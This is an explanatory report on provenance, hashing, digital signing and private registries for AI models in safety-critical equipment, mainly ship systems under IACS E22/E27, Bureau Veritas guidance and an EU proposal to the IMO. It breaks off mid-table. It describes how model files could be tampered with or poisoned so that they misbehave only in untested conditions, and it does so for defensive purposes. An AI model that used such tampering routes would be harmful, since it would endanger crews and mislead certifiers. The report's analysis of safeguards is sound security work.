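# Provenance, signing and private registries for AI models in safety-critical equipment

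## How AI models reach safety-critical equipment

Safety-critical equipment is equipment whose failure can kill or injure people, destroy property or pollute the environment. Examples include a ship's steering gear, an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes and an infusion pump. Makers of such equipment have relied on software for decades, and some now add AI models. A model is a trained component that turns inputs, such as camera images, into outputs, such as a box around another vessel. Its behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted during training, not from rules that a programmer wrote.

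The company that sells the equipment often did not train the model from scratch. Google, which helped develop a tool for signing models, describes three stages in building products on advanced models: training a large general model, adapting it to a task, and putting the adapted model into an application. Different teams, sometimes in different companies, usually handle these stages and pass the model along as files. Someone could alter or swap the files at each handover. This risk raises the question of whether equipment rules should require proof of where a model came from, a cryptographic signature on it, and storage in a controlled registry.

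### What a model file contains

ResNet50 is an image-recognition model that many developers use as a starting point. PyTorch's *resnet50*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library, lists 25,557,032 parameters and a file size of 97.8 megabytes. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model responds to an image, and at four bytes each they fill almost the entire file. They come from training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An engineer who opens the file sees millions of decimals and cannot tell from them what the model will do.

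To use the weights, software also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations that use them, and instructions for preparing each image. For its older ResNet50 weights, the PyTorch library resizes an image to 256 pixels before cutting out the centre; for its newer ones, it resizes to 232. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that the wrong preparation can lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs. In Microsoft's *resnet-50*, a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the preparation settings are in a 266-byte file, separate from the weight files of more than 100 megabytes. Editing the settings file could damage the model's performance without changing any weights, so a check on the model has to cover the whole set of files. Some file formats can also carry program code that runs when a computer loads the model.

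### One detector, from download to ship

Bureau Veritas, which sets technical rules for ships, includes a sample description of a camera-based detector for vessels and obstacles at sea in its guidance note *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025). The "model origin" entry is a single line: the developer used a pretrained ResNet50 "for feature extraction". This means the developer kept the layers that had already learned to pick out edges, textures and shapes, and trained the model to apply them to ships.

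The chain begins when a developer downloads a model, but the name ResNet50 can refer to several different files. PyTorch alone offers two sets of weights with the same parameter count and file size. One classifies 76.1% of ImageNet test images correctly on the first guess, and the other 80.9%. The default is currently the newer set, but PyTorch warns that this may change between library versions. NVIDIA's *ResNet50 pretrained weights (PyTorch, AMP, ImageNet)* has a modified architecture but is nearly the same size. Microsoft's repository holds the model in four weight formats. Contributors added three of them after the first upload, one through an automated conversion account. CollectionStudio's *resnet-50* duplicates that repository under a different account.

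Several people could therefore tamper with the file at this point. The publisher's staff can replace it, and so can anyone who takes over their account. A stranger can post an altered copy under a similar name and wait for someone to download it. PyTorch also keeps downloaded weights in a folder on the developer's computer, where anyone with access to that machine could replace them.

The developer then retrains the downloaded model. In the Bureau Veritas sample, the developer trains for up to 50 passes over the data, compares several configurations and arrives at version 2.1. Another table in the same guidance lists 50,000 labelled images of vessels and obstacles from an outside company. The resulting detector can be much larger than the model it was built from. PyTorch's basic ResNet50 detector, for example, has 41.8 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for the original ResNet50.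 An investigator could still find the public weights inside the new file if the developer froze the inherited layers, but a simple comparison would not identify the download if training changed them.

The people who could interfere now include the image supplier, the workers who labelled the images, the supplier's engineers and anyone who can write to the disks that hold half-finished versions of the model. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) that badly set storage permissions or inadequate signing could let an insider alter weights and compromise many downstream products without anybody noticing.

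A ship's computer may have less memory than the training machine, or a different kind of chip, so an engineer may convert the detector before delivery. A common method is quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision. PyTorch offers a quantised ResNet50 that takes up 25.0 megabytes, compared with 97.8 for the original. It has the same number of parameters, and its first guess is correct 80.3% of the time instead of 80.9%. Chip makers also have their own formats. Qualcomm's *ResNet50* comes in the company's .dlc format, in the exchange format ONNX and in precompiled versions. The converted file behaves almost like the original, but its bytes are very different. Because everyone expects this difference, an engineer could feed a different model into the converter, or an attacker could tamper with the converter itself, without the mismatch raising suspicion.

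Installation gives more people access to the model. In the guidance's sample setup, onboard servers send route recommendations to the navigation system. Such a system may have to pass a factory acceptance test in front of an inspector before it goes to the ship. After the test, the supplier's service engineers, shipyard staff and subcontractors may all have access to the servers. If one of them loads another file, the test report no longer describes the installed model. The report lists software versions, but whoever replaces the file can give the new one the same version number.

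Updates send new models through the supply chain for as long as the ship is in service. In the Bureau Veritas sample, these models reach the ship by satellite from a cloud service. A specimen maintenance report records that an object-detection model was replaced between midnight and 00:12:30 on 15 January 2025 to improve detection of small vessels at night and in moderate fog. Anyone who controls the supplier's cloud account could send a different model to every ship that takes its updates, and a technician on board could replace the model on that ship.

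### The means of checking a model

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes a single weight in the detector, the hash changes. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* gives the example file name resnet18-bfd8deac.pth, where "bfd8deac" is the start of the file's hash. According to documentation at Caffe2, a related library, the download software uses these digits to verify the file's contents. Eight digits allow about 4.3 billion combinations, which is enough to catch a damaged download, but a determined attacker could search for a match. The full hash has 64 digits, and nobody has a practical way to forge one. But a matching hash shows only that two files are identical, so a shipyard that takes both the detector and its hash from the same tampered web page could miss the tampering.

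With a *digital signature*, the supplier uses a secret private key to compute a value from the file, and the shipyard checks that value with a matching public key. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the detector works in fog, or whether somebody poisoned it (tampered with the training data or weights so that it misbehaves) before the supplier signed it. Google's case for signing likewise assumes that nobody compromised the training infrastructure. A thief who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

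The yard still has to know whose key it is using. A digital *certificate* is a signed document in which an issuer vouches that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation. It does not show that the named party is careful or honest. In shipping, "certificate" normally means a document in which an inspecting body confirms that equipment met its rules. Google recommends Sigstore, a set of signing tools that ties each signature to an identity the developer or build system already has, so developers don't have to guard a key for years.

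*Provenance* is the record of who made a model, from what data and earlier models, and how they changed it. For the detector, a good record would name the exact ResNet50 file, the 50,000 images, the training settings and the conversion tool. An investigator can use it to trace a fault to its source. But a record's quality depends on the people who keep it, and records for public models can lack detail from the start. Hugging Face's *microsoft-resnet-50*, a description of the model in Microsoft's Azure catalogue, has a disclaimer saying that Hugging Face's staff wrote the description because the team that released ResNet had not written one.

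An *attestation* is a signed statement about a model. For example, the detector's supplier might sign a statement that version 2.1 reached an accuracy of 0.905 on its test images, a figure from Bureau Veritas's specimen evaluation report. The signature ties the statement to the supplier and to a specific file, so the supplier cannot quietly revise it later. Somebody still has to check separately whether the figure is true and whether the test images resembled the waters where the ship will sail.

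A *private registry* is a store with controlled access that holds the exact model versions an organisation has checked and approved. If the supplier's engineers may fetch ResNet50 only from such a store, a copy from an unknown account is hard to introduce, and engineers who request the same entry get the same file. The protection depends on how well the organisation examined the model before admitting it. It also ends when the file leaves the store, unless somebody compares the installed copy with the registry's.

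An *AI bill of materials* lists the models, datasets and software in a system, and where each came from. If researchers discover that a public ResNet50 file is malicious, a shipowner with these lists can quickly find the affected detectors without writing to every supplier. An entry that gives only the name "ResNet50" would be nearly useless for this, because many files share that name. Readers also cannot tell from the list alone what its author left out, or whether the file on board is the one described.

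### Classification, type approval and the parties involved

"Classification" has two meanings in ship rules. In the older one, a classification society sets technical rules for ships and inspects ships against them. *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), traces the practice to marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in eighteenth-century London. They graded each ship's hull with a letter and its equipment as good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the words for equipment, hence the expression "A1". A modern ship is either in class or out of it. IACS members class more than 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade. IACS stresses that a society's certificate attests only that the ship complies with the society's rules, and is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness.

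The other meaning is the grading of equipment by how much harm its failure could do. IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), also known as E22, sets the association's minimum requirements for shipboard computers and divides systems into three categories. Failure of a category I system, such as entertainment or closed-circuit television, does not lead to danger. Failure of a category II system, such as the controls for cargo containment, could eventually lead to danger, and failure of a category III system, such as propulsion or steering control, could do so immediately. Category II and III systems need a certificate from the society for the particular ship, but the society does not normally check category I systems.

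The vessel detector's category depends on its use. If it only draws boxes on a screen, it resembles the television system in category I. If it feeds the steering control, it is easy to argue for category III. IACS wants systems graded ship by ship, and it excludes those under statutory regulations, including the navigation equipment that the SOLAS safety convention requires. The same ResNet50 file could therefore get a full inspection on one ship and almost none on another.

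*Type approval* applies to a product design. A classification society examines the documents, tests the standard functions and declares that the design meets minimum requirements. Suppliers seek it for equipment they manufacture routinely. Each individual system usually still needs inspection, because each ship has its own settings and connections.

Three parties carry most of the responsibility. The *supplier* delivers the equipment or software. The *integrator* makes the separate systems work together; by default this is the shipyard during construction and the owner once the ship is in service. The *certifier* checks the result against the rules. For ships this is the classification society, and in some other industries it is a public authority or an accredited test body. The publisher of ResNet50 does not clearly fit any of these roles. IACS defines a supplier as a contracted or subcontracted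 provider, and a developer who downloads a free model under an open licence has no supply contract with whoever posted it. Bureau Veritas lists a role for third parties who supply pretrained models, but only in guidance.

### Four views on what the rules should require

Some argue that existing software rules suffice, since a model is software and those rules already call for version control, testing and change records. Advocates of signing want the rules to require a signature on every model before approval, so that the approval applies to one exact file. A stricter proposal would allow only models from a controlled registry into the equipment, ruling out direct downloads from public sites. Others would keep the current rules and have buyers, such as shipowners, airlines and hospitals, set the terms by contract.

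## The view that existing software rules are enough: the case of ships

Shipping is a good test of the view that existing software rules are enough. IACS has applied its computer requirements, E22, to ships ordered since 2008, and it completely revised them in 2023. The revised text covers ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024.

IACS does not mention AI in E22, so it does not argue there that the requirements are enough for AI. The view that they are enough rests on the wording of the rules and on practice, since AI equipment is already entering service without rules of its own. European Commission officials take the opposing view in *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), a draft proposal to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. They argue that existing IMO rules do not deal with the particular risks of AI in navigation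 and radio equipment.

### The argument that weights are configuration data

E22 applies to systems according to what they do. It covers shipboard control, alarm, monitoring, safety and internal communication systems that depend on software and are subject to classification. An engine alarm covered by E22 remains covered even if engineers trained part of its software instead of writing it.

IACS also defines "parameterization", which means configuring and tuning software by changing its parameters. This does not usually require programming, and the supplier or a service company normally does it. For example, a technician might change the temperature at which an engine alarm sounds, which changes one number in the settings and leaves the program the same. Retraining ResNet50 on pictures of ships similarly leaves the code that runs the model the same, but changes up to 25.6 million numbers.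 Bureau Veritas also uses the word "parameters" for models, and gives weights as its first example. On this reading, weights are configuration data, and every duty that E22 attaches to configuration applies to them.

If that reading seems strained, the model can be treated as software instead. IACS defines "software master files" as the original source of the software, and accepts that for a commercial off-the-shelf product these may be binary files that people can't read. A file of model weights is similar. Either way, the supplier has to identify the model, protect it and control changes to it.

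A supporter could add that origin matters less than behaviour. Shipyards have long installed operating systems and software libraries whose source code they have never seen, and surveyors have judged the finished system by whether the alarm sounds when it should. If a model passes the same tests, there seems little reason to hold its history against it. This argument is strong for ordinary faults, which tests have a fair chance of exposing, but much weaker for deliberate tampering, because an attacker can alter a model so that it misbehaves only in conditions that testers are unlikely to try.

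Another argument for relying on the existing rules is that surveyors already know E22, suppliers already keep the records it requires, and separate rules for models would mean two sets of paperwork for one piece of equipment.

### How a model would pass through E22

Bureau Veritas gives predictive maintenance of marine engines as an example of machine learning at sea. A supplier might train a model to recognise the sensor readings that precede a bearing failure. IACS lists maintenance support and diagnostics under category I, and alarm and safety systems for propulsion machinery under category II. If the model only advises the engineer when to order a new bearing, it probably belongs in category I. If it sets off the engine-room alarm, it belongs in category II. If it can slow the engine by itself, the shipyard has good reason to treat it as part of the propulsion control system, which is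 category III.

The supplier needs a quality management system that follows a recognised standard such as ISO 9001 and includes procedures for identifying components and versions, acquiring software from others and verifying code. E22 also requires the supplier to have a method for telling apart the system, its software components and each revision of a component, and to keep using it for the life of the software. For a model, a hash would do this precisely. A label such as "bearing model 2.1" would also work, provided the supplier never gives it to two different files. IACS leaves the choice to the supplier, and the surveyor checks that the method is in use at the factory and again on board.

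The supplier then runs its own tests, including black-box tests, in which engineers feed in inputs and watch the outputs without looking inside the software. These tests must confirm that the software does what it should and copes with abnormal inputs, and that any parameterization is correct, complete and consistent. An engineer can easily check an alarm threshold by comparing the setting with its design value. The comparison between weights and settings is weakest here, because a trained model has millions of parameters and no list of design values to check them against. The supplier can only test how the whole model behaves, so the check on parameters adds nothing to the check on function.

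The classification society approves the programme for the factory acceptance test, and its surveyor watches the test. The supplier must normally run the project's own software on the hardware that will go into the ship. This is valuable for AI because an engineer may have quantised the model for that hardware, and the test then covers the converted file rather than the trained original. But the society may agree to replica or simulated hardware. A second witnessed test follows installation. Both test reports list the software versions, so comparing them would reveal a declared change between the factory and the ship, but not an undeclared one.

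The clause on master files is the closest E22 comes to requiring signing or a registry. The supplier must define who has authority over these files and which "tools and mechanisms" protect their integrity. A signed model in a controlled store would clearly comply, but a folder with restricted access might too, because IACS does not name a technique or set a minimum strength.

It is also unclear what counts as the master file of a trained model. For custom-made software, IACS suggests readable source code, from which a programmer can rebuild the program. The closest equivalent for the bearing model would be the downloaded model, the sensor data and the training script together. If the supplier treats all of these as master files, it must protect them from the download onward. If it names only the finished weights, the duty starts when training ends, and tampering with the training data would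 not breach the clause. Both readings are reasonable, but a supplier would normally prefer the second because it costs less.

### Changes after the factory test

The clauses on change are the best evidence for the view that existing rules are enough. After the factory test, the supplier must manage every change to the system under a written procedure. IACS gives new versions of acquired software and "changes to configurable parameters" as examples. A retrained model fits at least one of these, whether its weights count as software or as parameters.

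Before making a change, the organisation responsible must carry out an impact analysis to determine how critical the change is, which documents it affects, what tests it needs, and whether the owner or the classification society must approve it first. The supplier then verifies the change as far as practicable before installing it. Further checks on board must show that the change has had the intended effect and has not damaged anything else. It must be possible to return to the previous version if the new one fails. A change record gives the purpose and a description of the change, the main conclusions of the impact analysis, the new version and the test results.

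These steps suit models well. Retraining can alter weights throughout a model, so an update meant to improve detection at night, like the one in the Bureau Veritas maintenance report, may worsen it in daylight. A regression test is designed to catch this. If the problem appeared only at sea, the crew or a technician could restore the old model. An investigator could later read why the supplier had made the change.

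The procedure does depend heavily on the judgement of whoever does the impact analysis, because the result decides how much of the remaining procedure they must follow. A supplier that regards retraining as a routine adjustment could do little testing and conclude that it doesn't need prior approval. Surveyors generally check change records at the annual survey, so a new model could be in use for months before anyone from the classification society reads about it. E22 gives no example of a model update that would need prior approval. A clarification from IACS could fix this without a new set of rules.

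### What E22 does not cover

E22 does not require a record of where software came from. The system description must cover functions, interfaces, network layout, power supply and failure modes, among other things, but it need not include who wrote the software or which earlier versions it was built from. The quality system must cover acquiring software from suppliers, but IACS does not list what the buyer should find out or mention training data. The maker of the bearing alarm could therefore meet every clause without knowing who uploaded the model it started from.

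E22 also does not require a hash or digital signature on software files. Its most specific requirement against altered data is that wireless links must deliver messages unchanged. Each system must be able to report its name, version, identifier and manufacturer. IACS recommends that systems also report their software status automatically to a logging system on the ship. These reports would help an owner keep track of models only if the supplier gave each model its own version number.

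Most of these checks do not apply to category I systems. They need no factory test, and the society does not normally look at their change procedures. It can ask for information to confirm the category, or to make sure that the system does not influence anything in category II or III. That safeguard deals with connections between machines and fits less well where the connection is a person. A detector that only draws boxes on a screen controls nothing, but an officer who has learned to trust it may turn the ship because of what it shows. The European Commission warns of this tendency to accept erroneous output without question, which is called automation bias.

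The exclusion of equipment under statutory regulations matters even more, because much of the AI on ships is on the bridge. The European Commission lists radar that classifies objects, electronic charts that warn of grounding, traffic analysis based on ships' identification signals, and radio equipment that ranks distress alerts. The SOLAS convention covers all of these as navigation or radio equipment. E22's rules on master files, impact analysis and rollback therefore do not bind the makers of this equipment, even though the rules might suit the models inside it.

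IMO has partly filled this gap with guidance. *Draft guidelines for software maintenance of shipboard navigation and communication equipment* (2025), submitted by the flag states Liberia and the Marshall Islands, proposed a controlled and standardised process for maintaining this equipment. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) includes guidelines on the subject among the circulars the committee approved in May 2026. This helps the case for relying on software rules, since navigation software now has its own maintenance process. But guidelines do not bind a supplier the way a condition of class does.

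The rules that apply also depend on the ship's age. A unified requirement takes effect through the rules of each classification society. The Polish Register of Shipping, for example, based a publication on the revised IACS text and made it mandatory, where applicable, from 1 July 2024. For ships with earlier building contracts, the 2023 revision of E22 is only optional guidance, and an earlier revision applies instead. A ship ordered in 2018 could therefore receive an AI system in 2026 without being subject to the current version of the change procedures described above.

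### The cybersecurity requirements

IACS deals with deliberate interference in two companion documents. *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), known as E26, covers the ship as a whole, and *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023), known as E27, covers the individual systems that suppliers deliver. Like the revised E22, E27 applies to ships contracted from 1 July 2024. The Croatian Register of Shipping's *Rules for the Classification of Ships* (2026) still refer to the 2023 revisions of E26 and E27.

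E27 covers navigation and radio systems, which E22 excludes. For this equipment, a classification society may accept another standard, IEC 61162-460, in place of E27's technical security requirements, as long as the ship meets E26. The detector on the bridge can therefore be subject to binding security rules even though E22's change procedures do not apply to it.

The supplier must give the society an inventory of the system. For each software component, the inventory must list the hardware it runs on, the manufacturer, the product type, a short description and the version. At the survey, the supplier must show that the delivered system matches the inventory. For the vessel detector, one line could read "object-detection application, version 2.1", with the name of the company that sold it. IACS gives application software and utility software as examples of components. It does not require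 a separate line for a model inside an application, or for the public model the supplier built it from.

The 2022 version of E27, which IACS withdrew before it took effect, would have given the configuration-data argument firmer support. It called for a list that included databases and configuration files. The inventory in the 2023 revision mentions neither. A supplier could still list the weights voluntarily, and a surveyor could ask about them, but the document no longer prompts either to do so.

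*IACS UR E27 Cybersecurity Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the American classification society ABS, explains that third-party equipment inside a system must also comply, and that its maker should supply the evidence. This works for a network switch, whose manufacturer wants to make the sale, but the publisher of a free model has no such incentive. It is also doubtful that a downloaded file counts as "equipment", a term E27 applies to things such as computers, firewalls and controllers.

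Several of E27's technical requirements would protect a model. Users must have no more access than their work requires. Systems must restrict the transfer of code and data from portable devices, keep audit records of configuration changes, and have protection against malicious code and unauthorised software. A system that communicates over an outside network must use cryptography to detect changes to information in transit, and must refuse access unless an authorised person on board approves it.

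These measures offer real protection to the satellite updates in the Bureau Veritas example. An integrity check would probably detect a new model that an attacker had altered in transit, and somebody on the ship would have to approve the connection. But the measures would help little if the attacker had already replaced the model in the supplier's cloud storage, because the link would then deliver the wrong file intact.

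Protection is also weaker once the file is on the ship's disk. IACS took E27's technical requirements from IEC 62443-3-3, an industrial security standard. It included the requirements on the integrity of communications and protection against malicious code, but omitted requirement 3.4, which covers unauthorised changes to stored software and information. This is the requirement most relevant to a technician with legitimate access who overwrites the weights. A supplier could argue that the clause on unauthorised software covers this case, but altered weights contain no malicious code for a virus scanner to detect.

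### What the development rules require on signing and outside components

E27 also has a section on how suppliers develop their products. IACS requires them to consider security at every phase, from requirements analysis to the end of the product's life, and adopts seven practices from IEC 62443-4-1, an industrial standard for secure development.

| Practice | What the supplier must do | What this means for a model |
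|---|---|---|
| SM-8, signing keys | Protect the private keys it uses for code signing, "if applicable" | The supplier need not sign the model, but must guard the key if it signs software |
| SUM-2, information about updates | Tell users which versions a security patch is for, how to install and verify it, and what the risks are of leaving it out | This applies to a new model only if the new model is a security update |
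| SUM-3, updates to acquired software | Tell users whether the product works with a new version of, for example, the operating system | The supplier need not say where an acquired component came from |
| SUM-4, delivery of updates | Give users a way to verify that a security update is authentic | A signature would meet this, though IACS does not insist on one |
| SG-1 to SG-3, security documentation | Describe the product's defences, the protection it needs from its surroundings, and how to harden it | The documents could cover tampering with model files if the supplier thinks of it |

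IACS explains that the clause on signing keys applies where a system includes software with a digital signature that lets the user verify its authenticity. The supplier must then show who is responsible for the key and how it controls access, with measures such as locked rooms and special hardware for storing it. The clause does not require suppliers to sign their software, and it does not affect those that don't.

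The duty to make updates verifiable goes further because it applies to every supplier, but it covers only security updates. A supplier that retrains a detector to work better in fog could reasonably conclude that the duty does not apply, because the update doesn't fix a security flaw. Most model updates are likely to be performance improvements like this one. If IACS extended the clause to all software updates, including new weights, it would close much of the gap without having to mention AI.

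IACS did not adopt the two practices in IEC 62443-4-1 that deal most directly with outside components: SM-9, on security requirements for externally provided components, and SM-10, on components that third parties develop specially for the product. It also left out SM-6, on file integrity. The seven practices it did adopt are a minimum, so a careful supplier may well follow the others too. The clause on hardening guidelines mentions third-party components, but only in connection with how users should integrate the finished product. The section does not require a supplier to examine a pretrained model before building on it.

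Certificates show how classification societies may treat later changes. ABS's certificate for a system sold by Kongsberg Maritime, a Norwegian equipment maker, requires ABS engineers to review any change to hardware, software or firmware that might significantly affect cyber resilience. A new model that leaves the passwords, network settings and logging untouched would probably not require a review, even if it made the equipment much worse at its job. The supplier would have to catch that problem under E22, which does not apply to statutory navigation equipment.

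IMO's own work on cybersecurity is less specific. Its *Guidelines on maritime cyber risk management* (2026) contain high-level recommendations, and the IMO committee has approved a road map for a non-mandatory maritime cyber code by 2028.

### Guidance written for machine learning

Bureau Veritas wrote separate guidance for machine learning, NI692, which gives some idea of what a specialist would add to the ordinary software rules. Under NI692, the provider should document the model's task, architecture, learning approach, development process, limitations and version, and "when applicable, details on model origin". E22 has no equivalent of that last item.

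The guidance is much more detailed about data than about models. Bureau Veritas lists twelve items that providers and users should record for each dataset, including its provenance, usage rights, earlier processing, possible biases and storage location. The sample entries include problems that a list of software versions would not reveal. In one, most of the ship images date from daylight hours, which might affect accuracy at night. In another, the data has an open licence for non-commercial use, which would be a problem for a company that planned to sell the result.

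The sample does not break down the model's origin in the same way. Its single line on ResNet50 omits the publisher, the exact file and its hash. The list of sample datasets also omits ImageNet, although what the public model learned from it carries over into the finished detector. A developer who copied the sample would know much more about the images it bought than about the model it downloaded.

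Bureau Veritas also recommends documenting the responsibilities, accountability and qualifications of everyone who provides part of the system, including the supplier of a pretrained model. Developers can easily do this for a contracted company. If the model file came from a public account whose owner uses a pseudonym, the developer would have to leave the entry blank, which would at least show a surveyor that something was missing.

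The recommendations on updates are stricter than E22 in one respect. Every update should go through each stage of the life cycle again, including data checks and evaluation, so a supplier cannot skip stages by calling the change minor. If a change affects the system's intended operating conditions, the system should be approved again. Society staff can also reject a supplier's acceptance criteria. For example, Bureau Veritas says it might consider a maximum error rate of 0.3 insufficient.

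But NI692 is guidance, and its scope is narrow. It excludes language models, so it doesn't cover a supplier's maintenance assistant that relies on one. It excludes the integration of machine-learning systems into larger systems, though the sample detector is part of a system that sends route recommendations to the ship's navigation system. It also excludes cybersecurity, for which Bureau Veritas refers readers to a separate rule book, NR659, *Rules on Cybersecurity for the Classification of Marine Units*.

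A defender of existing rules could argue that they divide the work sensibly, with NI692 covering the quality of the model, E22 covering integration and change, and cybersecurity rules covering protection against attack. But the rules are hard to connect, because one engineer evaluates the model, another secures the computer and a third installs the software, and all three need to know they are dealing with the same file. NI692 calls for a version and E22 for unique identification, but neither requires a hash. If the supplier's version numbers are unreliable, a good evaluation report may describe a different model from the one on the ship.

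### The European proposal to the IMO

The European Commission drafted its proposal on behalf of the EU's 27 member states and itself, for a meeting of IMO's Maritime Safety Committee in May 2026. The Commission's covering document is dated 29 July 2026. In the draft, the Commission asks IMO to develop performance standards for AI that has a safety function in navigation and communication equipment. Under the proposed timetable, a sub-committee would work on the standards in 2027 and 2028, and the main committee would approve them afterwards.

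The Commission argues that a machine-learning system may be highly reliable in familiar conditions and then fail in extreme weather, with a degraded sensor or when it encounters an unfamiliar type of vessel. Reducing that risk depends on the data, the underlying model, the design, and secure development and deployment. The Commission says that existing IMO standards do not address these matters, and that neither SOLAS nor the code for safety management on ships offers a systematic way to assess them.

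It predicts that IMO's new code for autonomous ships will not provide sufficient procedures for assessing AI in this equipment. According to Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report*, a non-mandatory version took effect on 1 July 2026, and a mandatory one should follow on 1 January 2032.

The European Commission also says that without a common standard, certifiers must either turn down requests to certify AI equipment or approve it on inconsistent criteria. As an example of separate initiatives, it cites the Norwegian classification society DNV, which has introduced its own class notations for autonomous shipping technologies. If this account is right, it counts against the view that existing rules are enough, because a rule that certifiers cannot apply consistently gives buyers little assurance. However, the Commission does not report how many requests certifiers have refused or give an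 example of two certifiers that reached different results.

Its criticism also concerns IMO's rules, not those of IACS. The draft does not discuss E22's procedures for changes and master files. Someone could fully agree with the Commission about navigation equipment and still think E22 works well for an engine alarm. IMO could even adopt E22's change procedures for bridge equipment, which would address part of the complaint with an existing software rule.

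The proposed standards would cover risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight, transparency, traceability and documentation. The Commission uses "traceability" to mean being able to reconstruct key events and having enough information to assess whether the equipment meets safety expectations. It does not specifically propose a record of the model's origin, a signature or a controlled registry. The detailed standards could include these measures under cybersecurity or documentation, but the outline does not require them.

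Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must take the Act's safety requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. Manufacturers selling to European ships could therefore face AI requirements even if IMO moved slowly, although the Commission would prefer a single international standard to separate regional ones.

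In its proposal, the Commission says that the risks arise partly from how suppliers update AI systems, but it also assures IMO members that the standards would apply at type approval and would not prescribe maintenance procedures on board. If a supplier sent a ship a retrained model two years after type approval, the crew would still depend on software maintenance guidelines that do not bind the supplier.

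## The view that models should be signed before approval

E22 allows a supplier to protect a model with a digital signature but does not require one. If signing were required, the supplier would sign the model's files before the factory acceptance test, and the approval would name that exact version. A surveyor could then check whether the files on the ship were the ones that passed the test.

Most published arguments for signing come from the technology industry, particularly Google, NVIDIA, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security tools for freely shared software. They write for any company that uses AI, and mostly have cloud services in mind.

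### The case its proponents make

The argument for signing starts from the fact that nobody can find tampering by reading a model's weights. In 2023 Google compared training to the "build" that turns source code into a program, with the training data as one of the ingredients. A buyer of a model, like a buyer of software, wants to know who published it, what went into it and whether somebody replaced it afterwards. Google argued that inspecting the finished file does not answer these questions, so the evidence has to come from the people who made it.

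Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, gives two examples in the OpenSSF podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026). In the first, several accounts on Hugging Face have offered versions of Llama, Meta's family of models. One account belonged to Meta, and security researchers ran others to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model. In the second, interns sabotaged their colleagues' work by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training resumed from the corrupted copy and produced an inaccurate model.

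If Meta signed its models, anyone who checked the signature could identify the false Llama models. Signing would protect less against sabotage like the interns', because a company that signs only the finished model would sign the sabotaged version. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, advise checking the signature when a model is uploaded to a public site, when a company deploys it, and when another developer builds on it.

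CoSAI also argues that signing removes the need to trust the site that distributes the model. If the original developer signed the files, a hacked site cannot alter them without invalidating the signature. CoSAI says the risk of a malicious distributor is "completely eliminated", but this is too strong, because the site could still supply an old, validly signed version with a known fault.

Another claimed benefit of signing is accountability. A signature makes it hard for a developer to deny that it released a particular file, which would help an accident investigator if, for example, a signed detector steered a ship into a pier. Signing therefore seems more likely to support a claim against the developer than to prevent one, although CoSAI says that it makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures".

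### Recommendations and requirements

All of this is advice, and none of the organizations giving it asks a classification society or a safety regulator to refuse unsigned models. CoSAI "strongly" recommends signed claims about models and says that users "must" verify them, but it labels the paper as a work product outside the standards track. NVIDIA encourages other publishers to sign. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), a press release from the standards body that hosts CoSAI, describes the speed of adoption as the only open question.

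A draft specification that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, comes closest to compulsory wording. It uses the formal terms "MUST" and "SHALL" for signed records of training data, weights and quantisation. But it is an individual's draft, and even a finished specification of this kind binds only those who choose to follow it or whose customers insist on it.

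The case for requiring signatures is in some ways stronger than the case for recommending them. Where signing is voluntary, an attacker who alters a signed model can delete the signature. Many legitimate models have none, so the engineer who receives the file has no reason to suspect tampering. If the rules barred unsigned models from equipment, a missing signature would stop the installation.

Several proponents sell related products. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing as a key component of NVIDIA AI Enterprise, the company's paid software suite. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing format, sells security software for AI. CoSAI's main sponsors include the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Google's 2023 article recommends Google's own Cloud Build service, among others, for producing signed build records. However,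 the signing tool is free and the format is open, so a supplier can sign its models without buying anything from these companies. A more serious weakness is that the proponents describe attacks that signatures could expose but do not measure how often signatures have stopped one.

### How the OpenSSF format works

In June 2025 Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, published a common format for signing models of any type and size. It works as follows:

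1. The supplier runs a signing tool on the folder that holds the model. The tool computes a hash of every file, normally with the SHA-256 method, and can divide very large files into pieces.
2. The tool writes a *manifest*, a list that pairs each file's name and location with its hash.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the supplier's private key. Because the manifest contains all the hashes, this one signature covers every listed file.
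4. The tool saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, called model.sig by default. The supplier ships this file beside the model, whose own files stay exactly as they were.
5. The recipient's tool checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files that arrived and compares the results with the manifest.

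Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes two simpler methods, and the manifest avoids the problems with both. If a supplier signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one version with the settings from another, and every signature would still be valid. If the supplier signed one large file containing everything, a user who needed only part of the model would have to download and check the whole file. CoSAI points out that a manifest lets users check just the files they use. This would suit a collection such as Microsoft's ResNet50, which holds the same model in four weight formats.

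### An example with three files

Suppose a supplier delivers the vessel detector as three files, and somebody changes one byte of the weights while the files are in transit to the shipyard. The hashes below are invented and shortened to eight digits.

| File | Contents | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed at the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
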